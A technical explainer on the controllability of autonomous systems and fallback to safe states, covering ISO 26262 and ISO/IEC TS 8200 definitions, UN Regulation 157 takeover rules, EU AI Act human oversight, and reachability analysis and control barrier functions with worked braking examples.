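# Controllability of autonomous systems and the transition to a safe state under uncertainty

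## Controllability, safe states and fallback

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots, and software agents that send email or make purchases for their users. Controllability is the ability to bring such a system to a chosen condition or keep it there. For safety, that condition is a safe state, which causes no unacceptable harm and does not lead to any. Reaching or maintaining a safe state becomes urgent when a part fails, the surroundings change, or the sensors can no longer measure them reliably.

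ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, defines controllability as the driver's ability to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. It grades hazards from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this definition presupposes an attentive driver, which a driverless truck doesn't have. The truck is driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, and people disagree about where the timely reaction should come from instead.

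### States, inputs and faults

Engineers describe a machine by its state, the list of numbers that sums up its condition at one instant. For a car the list might hold position, heading and speed. Control inputs are the commands that a driver or computer can give: steering, braking, accelerating. A disturbance is any influence on the motion that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. If x is the state now, u the input and d the disturbance, the next state is

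x(next) = f(x, u, d)

where f stands for the physics of the machine. The inputs have limits, since brakes can produce only so much force. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on computer assistance for racing drivers, adds a failure set, which contains every state that already counts as a safety failure. For a racing car these are the states in which it has left the track or is touching another car.

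Under ISO 26262, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, and a failure is the resulting end of the component's intended behaviour. For example, a leaking brake line is a fault that can lead to a failure in which the brakes no longer slow the car. Faults make control harder because they can change f itself or remove some of the inputs, so that a command that worked a minute ago now has a different effect.

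Designers cannot promise safety everywhere, so they design each system for a set of conditions, such as particular roads, weather and speeds, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Safety with Agency* likens the ODD to a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers, because it fixes the conditions under which they can demand safe operation. A vehicle can be at risk even when every part works, for example if heavy rain starts and its ODD excludes heavy rain.

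Fallback is the response when normal operation cannot or should not continue. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, gives two triggers: a breach of the ODD's limits, and a failure in the driving system that affects how it drives. Either a person then resumes driving, or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped condition. How the vehicle stops varies widely. In the examples accompanying BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might steer onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might halt on the spot. Standards differ on whether such a stop is always a safe state.

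### Harmless now, unsafe already

*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) introduces the set of states from which a system will hit an obstacle whatever it does. Its example is a robotic vehicle two metres from a large wall and moving towards it at 100 km/h. The vehicle has not yet hit anything, but no braking or steering command can now prevent the crash.

For a body moving in a straight line, the size of that set is easy to calculate. A body approaching an obstacle at speed v, with maximum deceleration a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it cannot avoid a collision if it is any closer than that. At walking pace, the region where a collision is unavoidable is barely larger than the obstacle. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the region four times as deep. A body that has already passed the obstacle and is moving away is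 in no danger from it at any speed.

The region can have more complicated shapes in more complicated surroundings. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of twisting corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid a collision, so the region includes the whole interior and any state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering. A car with no reverse gear in a dead-end alley cannot get out either, but unlike the aeroplane, it can stop and stay where it is. LaValle counts the car as trapped rather than bound to crash.

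Obstacles may also move, so *Inevitable collision states*, a paper on robot safety, defines such states using the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, distinguishes collision-free states from safe ones. A state is collision-free if the robot is not touching an obstacle. It is safe only if, in addition, some permitted control can keep the robot collision-free for all future time. This definition assumes that the surroundings stay fixed; if they change, whether a state is safe depends on how one assumes they will change. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to devices that supervise complex controllers, similarly distinguishes the states that a safety rule allows from the smaller set in which a machine with limited actuators can keep obeying the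 rule.

A safety check that measures only the distance to the nearest object will pass some states from which the system can no longer avoid a collision. A fallback has to begin while the system can still avoid one, even though nothing may seem wrong to a passenger at that point.

### Stopping, limping and carrying on

A system that suffers a fault may stop (fail-safe), continue with limits (fail-degraded), or continue as before on redundant parts (fail-operational). These are the usual terms, but engineers use them loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature and found many publications that used the terms without defining them, and definitions that overlapped or conflicted.

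Their own scheme classifies a system by whether it is still in a safe state, whether it still performs its function, and how well. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-degraded system keeps performing its function, but below normal performance, as when an engine's "limp home" mode lets a trip continue at reduced speed. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function at full performance. A system that cannot maintain a safe state is fail-unsafe.

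The labels apply to parts as well as to whole vehicles, and a part can have a different label from the system it belongs to. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steer-by-wire system, in which electronics control the steering and two motors, A and B, move the steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and a protective mechanism forces it into a state where it exerts no torque, motor A has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car requires, and fail-degraded if B can supply less than that but enough to drive safely. If B is too weak even for that, the car has no safe steering, even though motor A switched off as designed.

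Each label also holds only for particular combinations of faults. Car makers regularly assume one fault at a time, and a system that copes with any single fault may not cope with two. Stolte and colleagues note that one uncovered combination invalidates a label given to an entire system, so "fail-operational car" is at best shorthand for a claim about specific combinations of faults.

The terms "fail-degraded" and "fail-safe" are still used inconsistently. Shinde and colleagues list pulling over to the shoulder as a fail-degraded response, whereas Stolte and colleagues treat a vehicle stopped at the roadside as a possible end point of a fail-safe response. Both descriptions fit, because the car drives under limits for some seconds and then stops. A moving car cannot become safe simply by switching off, so to fail safe as a vehicle it needs working brakes, steering and some sensing.

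### Three kinds of uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the controller has accurate information about its own state, its physics and the position of every obstacle. In practice all three are uncertain, for different reasons.

A controller's estimate of the system's state may be wrong, because the controller works only from measurements. A sensor fault, for example, can degrade a car's estimate of its own position even though the brakes and traffic have not changed, and every calculation then starts from the wrong position.

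It may also be wrong about how the system will respond to commands, which means the error is in the equation's f. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tyre blowout, which changes the car's physical response. Loss of road friction does the same. The predicted stopping distance may then be off by a factor of two even if the position estimate is perfect.

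The behavior of others is harder to determine, because measurements of the present may not be enough to predict it. A driver in the next lane may cut in or yield, and can change course abruptly. Derajić describes two approaches. A planner can predict the most likely motion, which allows efficient driving but may fail when someone behaves in a way the prediction left out. Or it can assume only limits on how others move and prepare for the worst case within them. This second approach needs no accurate forecast, but in a dense crowd it can leave a robot with no permissible way forward, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Some methods for teams of robots avoid the choice by having every robot follow the same avoidance rule, but pedestrians and human drivers have not agreed to such a rule.

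A van parked beside a crossing shows how one of these uncertainties can change while the others stay the same. A pedestrian may be behind the van, so the set of safe states, in Zheng and colleagues' terms, shrinks, and a speed that was acceptable with a clear view is now too high. The van doesn't affect the car's brakes or how accurately the car can estimate its own position.

### The time budget

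A fault starts a clock. The hazard deadline is the time between a fault or critical event and the moment when nothing can prevent harm any longer. A monitor has to detect the trouble, the fallback has to start, and the manoeuvre has to reach a safe state, all before the deadline:

detection time + starting time + manoeuvre time ≤ hazard deadline

*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) sets out a similar sequence for networks of connected devices, with time stamps for the fault, its detection, the end of the reaction and the end of the tolerable interval. The design in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) has a normal channel and a fallback channel, and its switching logic must complete every switch-over within that interval. Diagnosis also takes time, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, holds that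 a high-risk task should not continue unchanged just because the system has not yet classified the fault.

The formula makes the deadline look more exact than it is. ISO 26262 has a closely related quantity, the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from a fault to the earliest possible hazardous event. Testers can record the start precisely, but Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) report in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that current practice relies on subjective judgement to identify the end. They propose calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as proximity, relative speed and visibility, and treating the hazardous event as beginning when the score crosses a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, though somebody still has to choose the threshold.

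A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) takes 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 seconds to stop and covers 30² ÷ (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres. Each second of delay before the brakes act adds another 30 metres. A deceleration of 4 m/s² is firm braking. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), the emergency phase of automatic braking starts when the system demands at least this deceleration.

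Suppose the car's main power supply fails and a reserve keeps the brakes and steering working for ten seconds. Stopping takes 7.5 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds to detect the failure and start braking.

If the danger is a stationary obstacle, it is better to measure the margin for delay in distance than in time. With 150 metres of clear road, braking uses 112.5 metres and leaves 37.5 for delay, which the car covers in 1.25 seconds. After that, a collision is inevitable at this rate of braking, although the obstacle is still more than 100 metres away. Comparing times would wrongly suggest that the car cannot stop even if it brakes immediately, since it needs 7.5 seconds to stop and would reach the obstacle in five at constant speed. It can stop in time because it slows down as it brakes and so takes longer to cover the distance.

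All three uncertainties reduce the same 37.5-metre margin. An error of ten metres in the car's position takes away a third of a second. A slippery surface that halves the deceleration to 2 m/s² doubles the braking distance to 225 metres, so the car could not have stopped before the obstacle even if it had braked immediately. Even on a dry road, it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 80 metres ahead. The car can change only its speed in advance, and at 15 metres per second it stops in about 28 metres.

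### Five views of controllability

Even people who use the same terms disagree about what makes a system controllable. Some define controllability as an outside party's power to intervene, as the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 does for AI systems. Control theorists try to prove that a system can remain within a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which some permitted action always keeps the system inside. Others rely on a simple, trusted backup and let the main controller act only while the backup could still take over safely. Planners that Zheng and colleagues call proactive keep a workable response open for each of several possible futures until it becomes clear which one is real. Driving standards and law require the fallback to suit the circumstances. UN News (2026) reported that the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that their automated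 driving systems pose no unreasonable risk.

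## Control as an outside party's power to intervene

On one view, an autonomous system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can observe it, take over from it and redirect it. The most detailed statement of this view is the ISO/IEC technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller (an authorised human or another external agent) to intervene in the system's functioning.

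The argument for putting control outside the system is that its designers cannot foresee everything it might do. Nobody can determine every output of a deep-learning model in advance, so such a system may always have unidentified states, as ISO/IEC points out. A safeguard that depends on the same model may fail along with it, but an outside agent can act without having foreseen the fault or being able to explain it. For example, a driver whose car drifts towards a barrier can steer back without knowing whether a dirty camera or a software bug caused the drift.

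This view of control also has practical advantages. It applies to both loan-approval programs and lorries, it doesn't require an equation of motion, and a tester can check whether a stop command works by sending one. The view also keeps someone accountable for what the system does, because a person can't oversee a machine that accepts no instructions.

### What a controller needs

ISO/IEC sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, which move it from one state to another. A drone that still streams perfect video after its command receiver fails meets only the first condition. A warehouse robot with a working stop button fails the first condition if its status light is stuck on green, because nobody can tell when to press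 the button.

These states are coarser than the lists of positions and speeds that describe a vehicle's motion, so a person can supervise them far more easily. ISO/IEC recommends states that are meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough for people to test them and act on them, and can be observed by qualified staff, for example through logs. Designers should also provide defined operations for entering each state. For an automated car, the states might be driving in lane, asking the driver to take over, pulling over and standing still.

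A controller gives a system instructions through control points, which are parts of its interface such as software functions, physical switches or subsystems that receive signals. The span of control is the subset of these points that serves a particular purpose. For example, a pavement delivery robot might have an emergency switch on its body, a radio receiver and a software function for changing its route. A remote operator can stop the robot through the receiver alone, but also needs the route function to send it round a closed street. An operator whose span covers only stopping cannot move the robot off a tram line.

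A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. In a transfer of control, one party disengages and another engages, sometimes with a confirmation that the new controller has control. According to ISO/IEC, a transfer does not in itself apply any control. A driver who has just grasped the wheel has control of the car, but the car is still following its old path. The driver has to notice the trouble, engage, choose an instruction and issue it, and then the car has to carry it out, with each step using up part of the time before the hazard deadline.

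The system's own response may also take time. ISO/IEC divides it into launching, when the system starts the necessary internal operations, and adaptation, when it adjusts to the way its surroundings react. When a car accelerates, for instance, air resistance rises and the car's stability changes, so subsystems such as electronic stability control may keep adjusting until it reaches the new speed. If a transition fails, the system may return to its original state and either try again or stay there. This is more useful for a server than for a car, which may have needed to leave its original lane. Control also takes time and energy and affects the surroundings, sometimes irreversibly.

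### Safe, unsafe and out of control

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that does not involve or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible instructions or cannot execute them, for example because communications have failed or resources have run out.

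If uncertain states count as unsafe, anyone who wants the system to keep running must show that it is safe. When a remote operator's screen freezes, the operator can't tell whether the robot is still behaving properly, and that alone is a reason to intervene. Without this rule, a manufacturer could make a system look safer by having it report fewer of its problems.

The rule is less helpful when every option is uncertain. Suppose fog leaves an automated car with no reliable measurement of the lane ahead or the hard shoulder. Driving on and pulling over both count as unsafe, and the definitions don't rank them, so someone still has to compare the risks. A deep-learning system may also always have unidentified states, so on a strict reading nobody could guarantee that it will stay in safe states. The rule therefore works better as a trigger for caution than as a test of a whole system.

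The reference to loss of control makes this definition stricter than one based on harm alone. A driverless car that has stopped in an empty car park with its electronics dead endangers nobody, but under ISO/IEC's wording it is not in a safe state because it cannot receive instructions. That seems too strict in this case, but less so if the car is blocking the exit of a fire station.

The specification also distinguishes being safe from operating as specified. In its example, a financial service's AI system for evaluating credit applications wrongly predicts that an applicant is unlikely to repay, and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but according to ISO/IEC this does not mean that it has entered an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while operating as specified. For example, a car may hold its lane at exactly the set speed while passing a parked van too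 fast to stop for a pedestrian stepping out from behind it.

A monitor that checked only for malfunctions would raise an alarm about the loan but not the car. However, the loan example depends on whose unwanted consequences count. An applicant who loses a house because of the refusal might dispute that the system stayed in a safe state.

### How many drivers could avoid the harm

In ISO 26262, the outside party is the driver. The standard's controllability classes rate how likely people are to avoid harm once a malfunction has created a hazard. C0 means controllable in general. C1 means at least 99% of drivers or other traffic participants can usually avoid harm. C2 lowers that threshold to 90%, as quoted from the standard in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. C3 means fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm.

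Engineers combine this class with two others. Severity runs from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for life-threatening and fatal ones. Exposure, from E1 to E4, reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. As EE World Online explains, an allocation table in the standard converts each combination into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Some combinations need no ASIL and call only for ordinary quality management (QM). For S3 hazards the results are:

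| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

A potentially fatal malfunction that can occur in everyday driving is rated D if fewer than 90% of drivers could cope with it, and B if 99% could. Higher levels require more work from the manufacturer. EE World Online reports that the standard's calculations of hardware failure probability apply only at levels B, C and D, and that software analysis is highly recommended at D and optional below it. So when engineers judge that drivers could cope with a malfunction, the manufacturer may develop the machine less rigorously.

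The percentages are hard to establish by experiment. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can avoid a certain harm, an experimenter needs to test 29 drivers if all of them succeed, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Showing the same for at least 99% of drivers takes 299 drivers, again with no failures. According to Electronic Design, engineers have to make many assumptions to assign an ASIL, even with the standard's guidance.

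### Ask, wait, stop

A controllability class estimates what drivers would do, and the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for cars so that drivers have the chance to intervene. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input, at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

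The sequence begins with a transition demand, which signals the driver to take over. If the reason is an event known in advance, such as the exit from a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather or a failure, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds of issuing the demand, it must escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, add one that the driver can feel.

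If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. The manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill in whichever reachable place reduces the risk most. The system should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², but may exceed this very briefly as a warning, or after a severe failure. Any braking demand above 5.0 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the regulation requires when a collision is imminent. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach a hard shoulder.

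At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4.0 m/s². If it does not slow down while waiting for the driver to respond, the whole sequence takes about 19 seconds and covers 524 metres. The system therefore has to request a takeover more than half a kilometre before a planned event.

The ten seconds are a guaranteed minimum for the driver, but experiments must determine whether they are enough. Some faults leave less time. For example, a car with ten seconds of reserve power would lose its brakes just as it began to need them if it waited that long. The regulation therefore allows the manoeuvre to start immediately after a severe failure of the lane keeping system or of the vehicle, such as a loss of power supply, so the driver may get no waiting period.

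A takeover request works only if someone can respond, so the system must also monitor the driver. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must warn the driver if it has detected fewer than two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

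In ISO/IEC's terms, the steering wheel and pedals are control points. During a transition demand, the driver can engage control by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of gaze. A sufficiently firm steering input from a driver holding the wheel normally works too. However, the system may weaken or suppress an input that creates an imminent risk of collision, and it may delay its own deactivation until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. Because the car then doesn't fully accept and execute instructions, it is less controllable by ISO/IEC's definition, although it may well be safer.

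Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The regulation thus lets the driver decide whether to continue but does not rely on the driver to stop the car.

The takeover times and braking limits date from the original regulation, which took effect in January 2021 and capped speeds at 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h but kept the same times and braking limits. Regulators have since adopted a supplement that limits the systems' ordinary lane changes to certain roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarizes the supplement and mentions no change to the takeover times or braking limits.

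### A legal duty to halt safely

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people in charge monitor them, interpret their output, and override or reverse it. Those people must also be able to interrupt a system through a stop button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state", and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much oversight a given system needs.

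Article 14's wording on halting covers the state the system stops in as well as the stop button. A switch that cut the power to a robot arm would interrupt it, but if the arm then dropped a heavy load on someone, it would not have halted in a safe state. The article does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what counts as one for each product. For credit software, it may be enough to stop issuing decisions and pass the applications to staff.

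The duty does not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards.

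Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. The EU's approval regulations for motor vehicles are listed in the Act's Annex I, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They belong to a group of product laws for which only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. It also requires the European Commission to add to the machinery rules requirements that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

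### When there is no driver

The definition in ISO 26262 seems to have no meaning when there is no driver to react. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, conclude that the standard's controllability classes cannot apply directly at automation Levels 4 and 5. Vehicles at these levels need no person to take over, within a limited set of conditions at Level 4 and anywhere at Level 5.

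The standard's classes can still apply when there is no driver, because the percentages also count other traffic participants. A driverless truck could therefore get a favourable rating if pedestrians could jump clear of it. But those pedestrians are not controllers in ISO/IEC's sense, since they have no authority over the truck and no control point to act through.

An assessor could instead put every hazard in C3 because no driver is there to help. That is cautious, but controllability would no longer distinguish between hazards. A slight pull to one side, which almost any driver could correct, would get the same class as a complete loss of steering. To that extent, the objection to the driver-based definition succeeds.

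The objection does not hold against ISO/IEC's broader definition, because a controller need not be human. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI task and one that provides the control and counts as an external agent. On this reading, a separate computer that monitors the driving software and can stop the truck is an outside party even though it travels in the same vehicle, and so is a remote operator. Shinde and colleagues take a similar step within ISO 26262 by proposing to rate how well a vehicle hands over to its own fallback.

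Replacing the driver with a computer changes what the percentages mean. For drivers, 90% is a share of a varied group of people. Every truck in a fleet has the same backup design, so any flaw in that design is present in all of them, and the backup's success rate has to be a share of situations. If the backup relies on the same sensors as the main system, it may also fail in the same situations. An onboard controller offers the protection of an outside party only to the extent that it doesn't share the faults of the system it controls.

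A controller, human or machine, also cannot help when no useful instruction is left. Once LaValle's robotic vehicle is too close to the wall to stop, it will hit the wall even if it meets both of ISO/IEC's conditions by reporting its state accurately and executing every braking command.

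## Control as a provable property of the system's motion

Many control theorists define controllability without mentioning a controller, because in cases like LaValle's vehicle no controller could prevent failure. For safety purposes, they call a system controllable if some permitted response can keep it out of the failure set from now on, despite any disturbance within stated limits. Whether such a response exists depends on the equations of motion, so a mathematician can prove or disprove that one exists.

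A proof covers every state in a set and every disturbance within specified limits, including combinations that no test has produced. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumes that society will expect driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after changing even one line of the planning software. If a separate filter enforces the proven limits, engineers can change the software it checks without a new proof.

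### Steering anywhere and staying safe

The word "controllable" already had a different meaning in control theory. Rudolf Kalman, the engineer who introduced this meaning around 1960, called a system controllable if suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other in finite time. A linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu, whose state has n numbers, is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The inputs can then influence every part of the state, directly or through the system's own dynamics.

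A car on a straight road passes the test. Its state is its position and speed, and its input, acceleration, changes the speed directly and the position through the speed. But the test puts no limit on the inputs or on the states the car passes through on the way. LaValle's vehicle could stop from 100 km/h within two metres if it could brake at 193 m/s², nearly twenty times the acceleration of gravity, which Kalman's definition allows. With realistic brakes and a reverse gear, it could still stop at any chosen position, but it would have to pass through the wall on the way.

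A system can also fail Kalman's test and still be safe. A car whose engine has died can't return to motorway speed, but with working brakes and a clear lane it can stop. Kalman's property requires that the system can reach every state, while safety requires only one acceptable trajectory. But that trajectory has to stay within the brakes' limits and avoid harm throughout.

### Sets that a system can stay inside

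The safety version centers on the controlled invariant set. In the notation used earlier, a set C is controlled invariant if, for every state x in C, there is a permitted input u that keeps the next state f(x, u, d) in C for every permitted disturbance d. The same condition then applies to the next state, so checking a single step from every state in C proves that the system can stay in C indefinitely. If C contains no failure states, a system that starts in C can always avoid failure.

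For example, a car can stop before an obstacle only from certain combinations of gap and speed. The set of these combinations is controlled invariant because, if the car brakes fully, the gap and the speed both shrink and the car can still stop. The set of all states with a gap of at least 50 metres is not controlled invariant, because a car exactly 50 metres away and approaching at 30 metres per second will leave that set in the next instant whatever it does.

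In continuous time, where there is no next step to check, it is enough to check the boundary of the set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this result to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. Suppose a smooth function h is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, the system stays in the set exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. A continuous path can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, and this condition prevents that.

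Another approach works backwards from failure by computing the backward reachable set of the failure set, which contains the states from which the system will eventually fail. Without disturbances, these are the states from which every permitted control leads to failure. If failure means a collision, they make up LaValle's region of inevitable collision. Zheng and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, the remaining states form the largest controlled invariant set that avoids failure. Computing either set therefore gives the same boundary.

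Disturbances enlarge the backward reachable set to include every state from which some permitted disturbance could force a failure despite the best control, even if the system could avoid failure under a milder disturbance. "Inevitable" here means "not preventable in the worst case".

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen et al., 2017) distinguishes the backward reachable set, the states from which a system fails exactly at the end of a period, from the backward reachable tube, the states from which it fails at some moment within the period. The tube is usually what matters for safety, because it includes failures before the end. For example, if two aircraft pass closer than the required five miles after two minutes but are well apart again after ten, their starting state belongs to the ten-minute tube but may be missing from the ten-minute set.

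### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes these sets by treating control as a game in which the controller acts to keep the system out of the failure set and the disturbance acts to push it in. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, with a negative sign inside the set. The score of a trajectory is the smallest value of l along it, so a trajectory that fails at any moment scores zero or less. The value function V(x) is the score from state x when both sides play optimally. If V(x) is positive, the controller can keep the system at least that far from the failure set throughout the period. If V(x) is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure.

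The calculation starts at the end of the period, where V equals l, and works backwards. With small time steps, the rule is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

The margin is the smaller of the present clearance and the best clearance the controller can secure from the next state. As the time step shrinks to zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation. Its solution also gives a controller, since the best u at each state is the one that attains the maximum.

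In this game the disturbance may depend on the controller's current command, but not on its future ones. This is because a guarantee has to cover whichever possible gust is worst for the command the pilot has chosen. Bansal and colleagues explain that this doesn't mean the wind reacts to the pilot.

For the car and the stationary obstacle, with no disturbance, one can calculate V by hand. The best control is full braking, so over a long enough period V = d − v²/(2a), where d is the current gap, v the speed and a the maximum deceleration. V is the gap that remains when the car has stopped.

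For most systems, the computation needs a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. Zheng and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about five variables, unless the problem splits into nearly independent parts. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that divides a system into overlapping subsystems and has produced exact sets for six- and ten-variable models of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). Where no exact split exists, engineers can treat some variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the unsafe set larger than necessary.

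### Filtering a command

A control barrier function avoids much of this cost because it needs only a valid safe set and not the largest one. The designer proposes a function h that is positive inside the set, as in Nagumo's theorem. That theorem restricts the system only at the boundary, which would let a car hold its speed until the last moment. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would be too strict, because the car could then never use up any of its margin. Ames and colleagues use a condition between the two:

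dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number, or more generally an increasing function of h. The margin can shrink at a rate at most proportional to what is left of it, so it never falls below h(0)e^(−αt) or reaches zero in finite time. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, some permitted input satisfies the condition.

Ames and colleagues give two theorems about this condition. Any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies it keeps the system inside the set, and steers it back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it slightly outside. Conversely, if any smooth controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, the function h that describes the set meets the condition there, so the condition does not rule out any such set.

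A computer can use the condition to filter commands from a driver or planner. If a command satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted command that does. For the many machines whose inputs enter the equations linearly, finding that command is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to filter commands continuously.

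Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle with gap d, speed v and acceleration u, and whose brakes are guaranteed to deliver a deceleration of a. The gap alone would not work as h, because its rate of change is −v, which the brakes can't alter instantly. The stopping distance has to be part of the function:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Requiring this to be at least −αh and solving for u gives a limit on the acceleration:

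u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Let v = 30 m/s, a = 4 m/s², d = 142.5 m and α = 0.5 per second. The stopping distance is 112.5 m, so h = 30 m. The limit is then 4 × (0.5 × 30 ÷ 30 − 1) = −2 m/s², so the car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. If the planner commands a constant speed, the filter replaces that command with braking at 2 m/s². If the planner is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter does not change the command.

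At the same speed but with a gap of 172.5 metres, the limit would be zero, so the car could hold its speed but not accelerate. At 112.5 metres it would be −4 m/s², which is full braking. As long as h starts positive, the limit never requires braking harder than the guaranteed 4 m/s². With a larger α, the car brakes later and harder. With α = 1, for example, it could still hold its speed at 142.5 metres.

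Filters of this kind have worked on real machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests from September 2024 on a modified F-16. A filter based on barrier functions blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the filter completed all 14 test points.

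The g-force test also shows that an aircraft can slightly exceed a limit proven for its model. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air and assumes that its g-force follows the command without overshooting, so capping the command at 4 g should also have capped the g-force. In flight, the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to lag in the actuators.

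### When the road breaks the assumption

A larger error can make the certificate false. Suppose the wet road allows braking at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 30 metres per second then takes 150 metres, and the car has 142.5. The filter still calculates a margin of 30 metres, but the true margin is minus 7.5, so the car can now avoid the obstacle only by steering around it.

The false certificate also makes the crash worse. If the car braked as hard as the road allowed from the start, it would hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h. If it braked only as hard as the filter required, beginning at 2 m/s², it would hit at about 34 km/h, with nearly twice the energy. The algebra was correct, but the proof assumed that the brakes could deliver 4 m/s², which they couldn't on this road.

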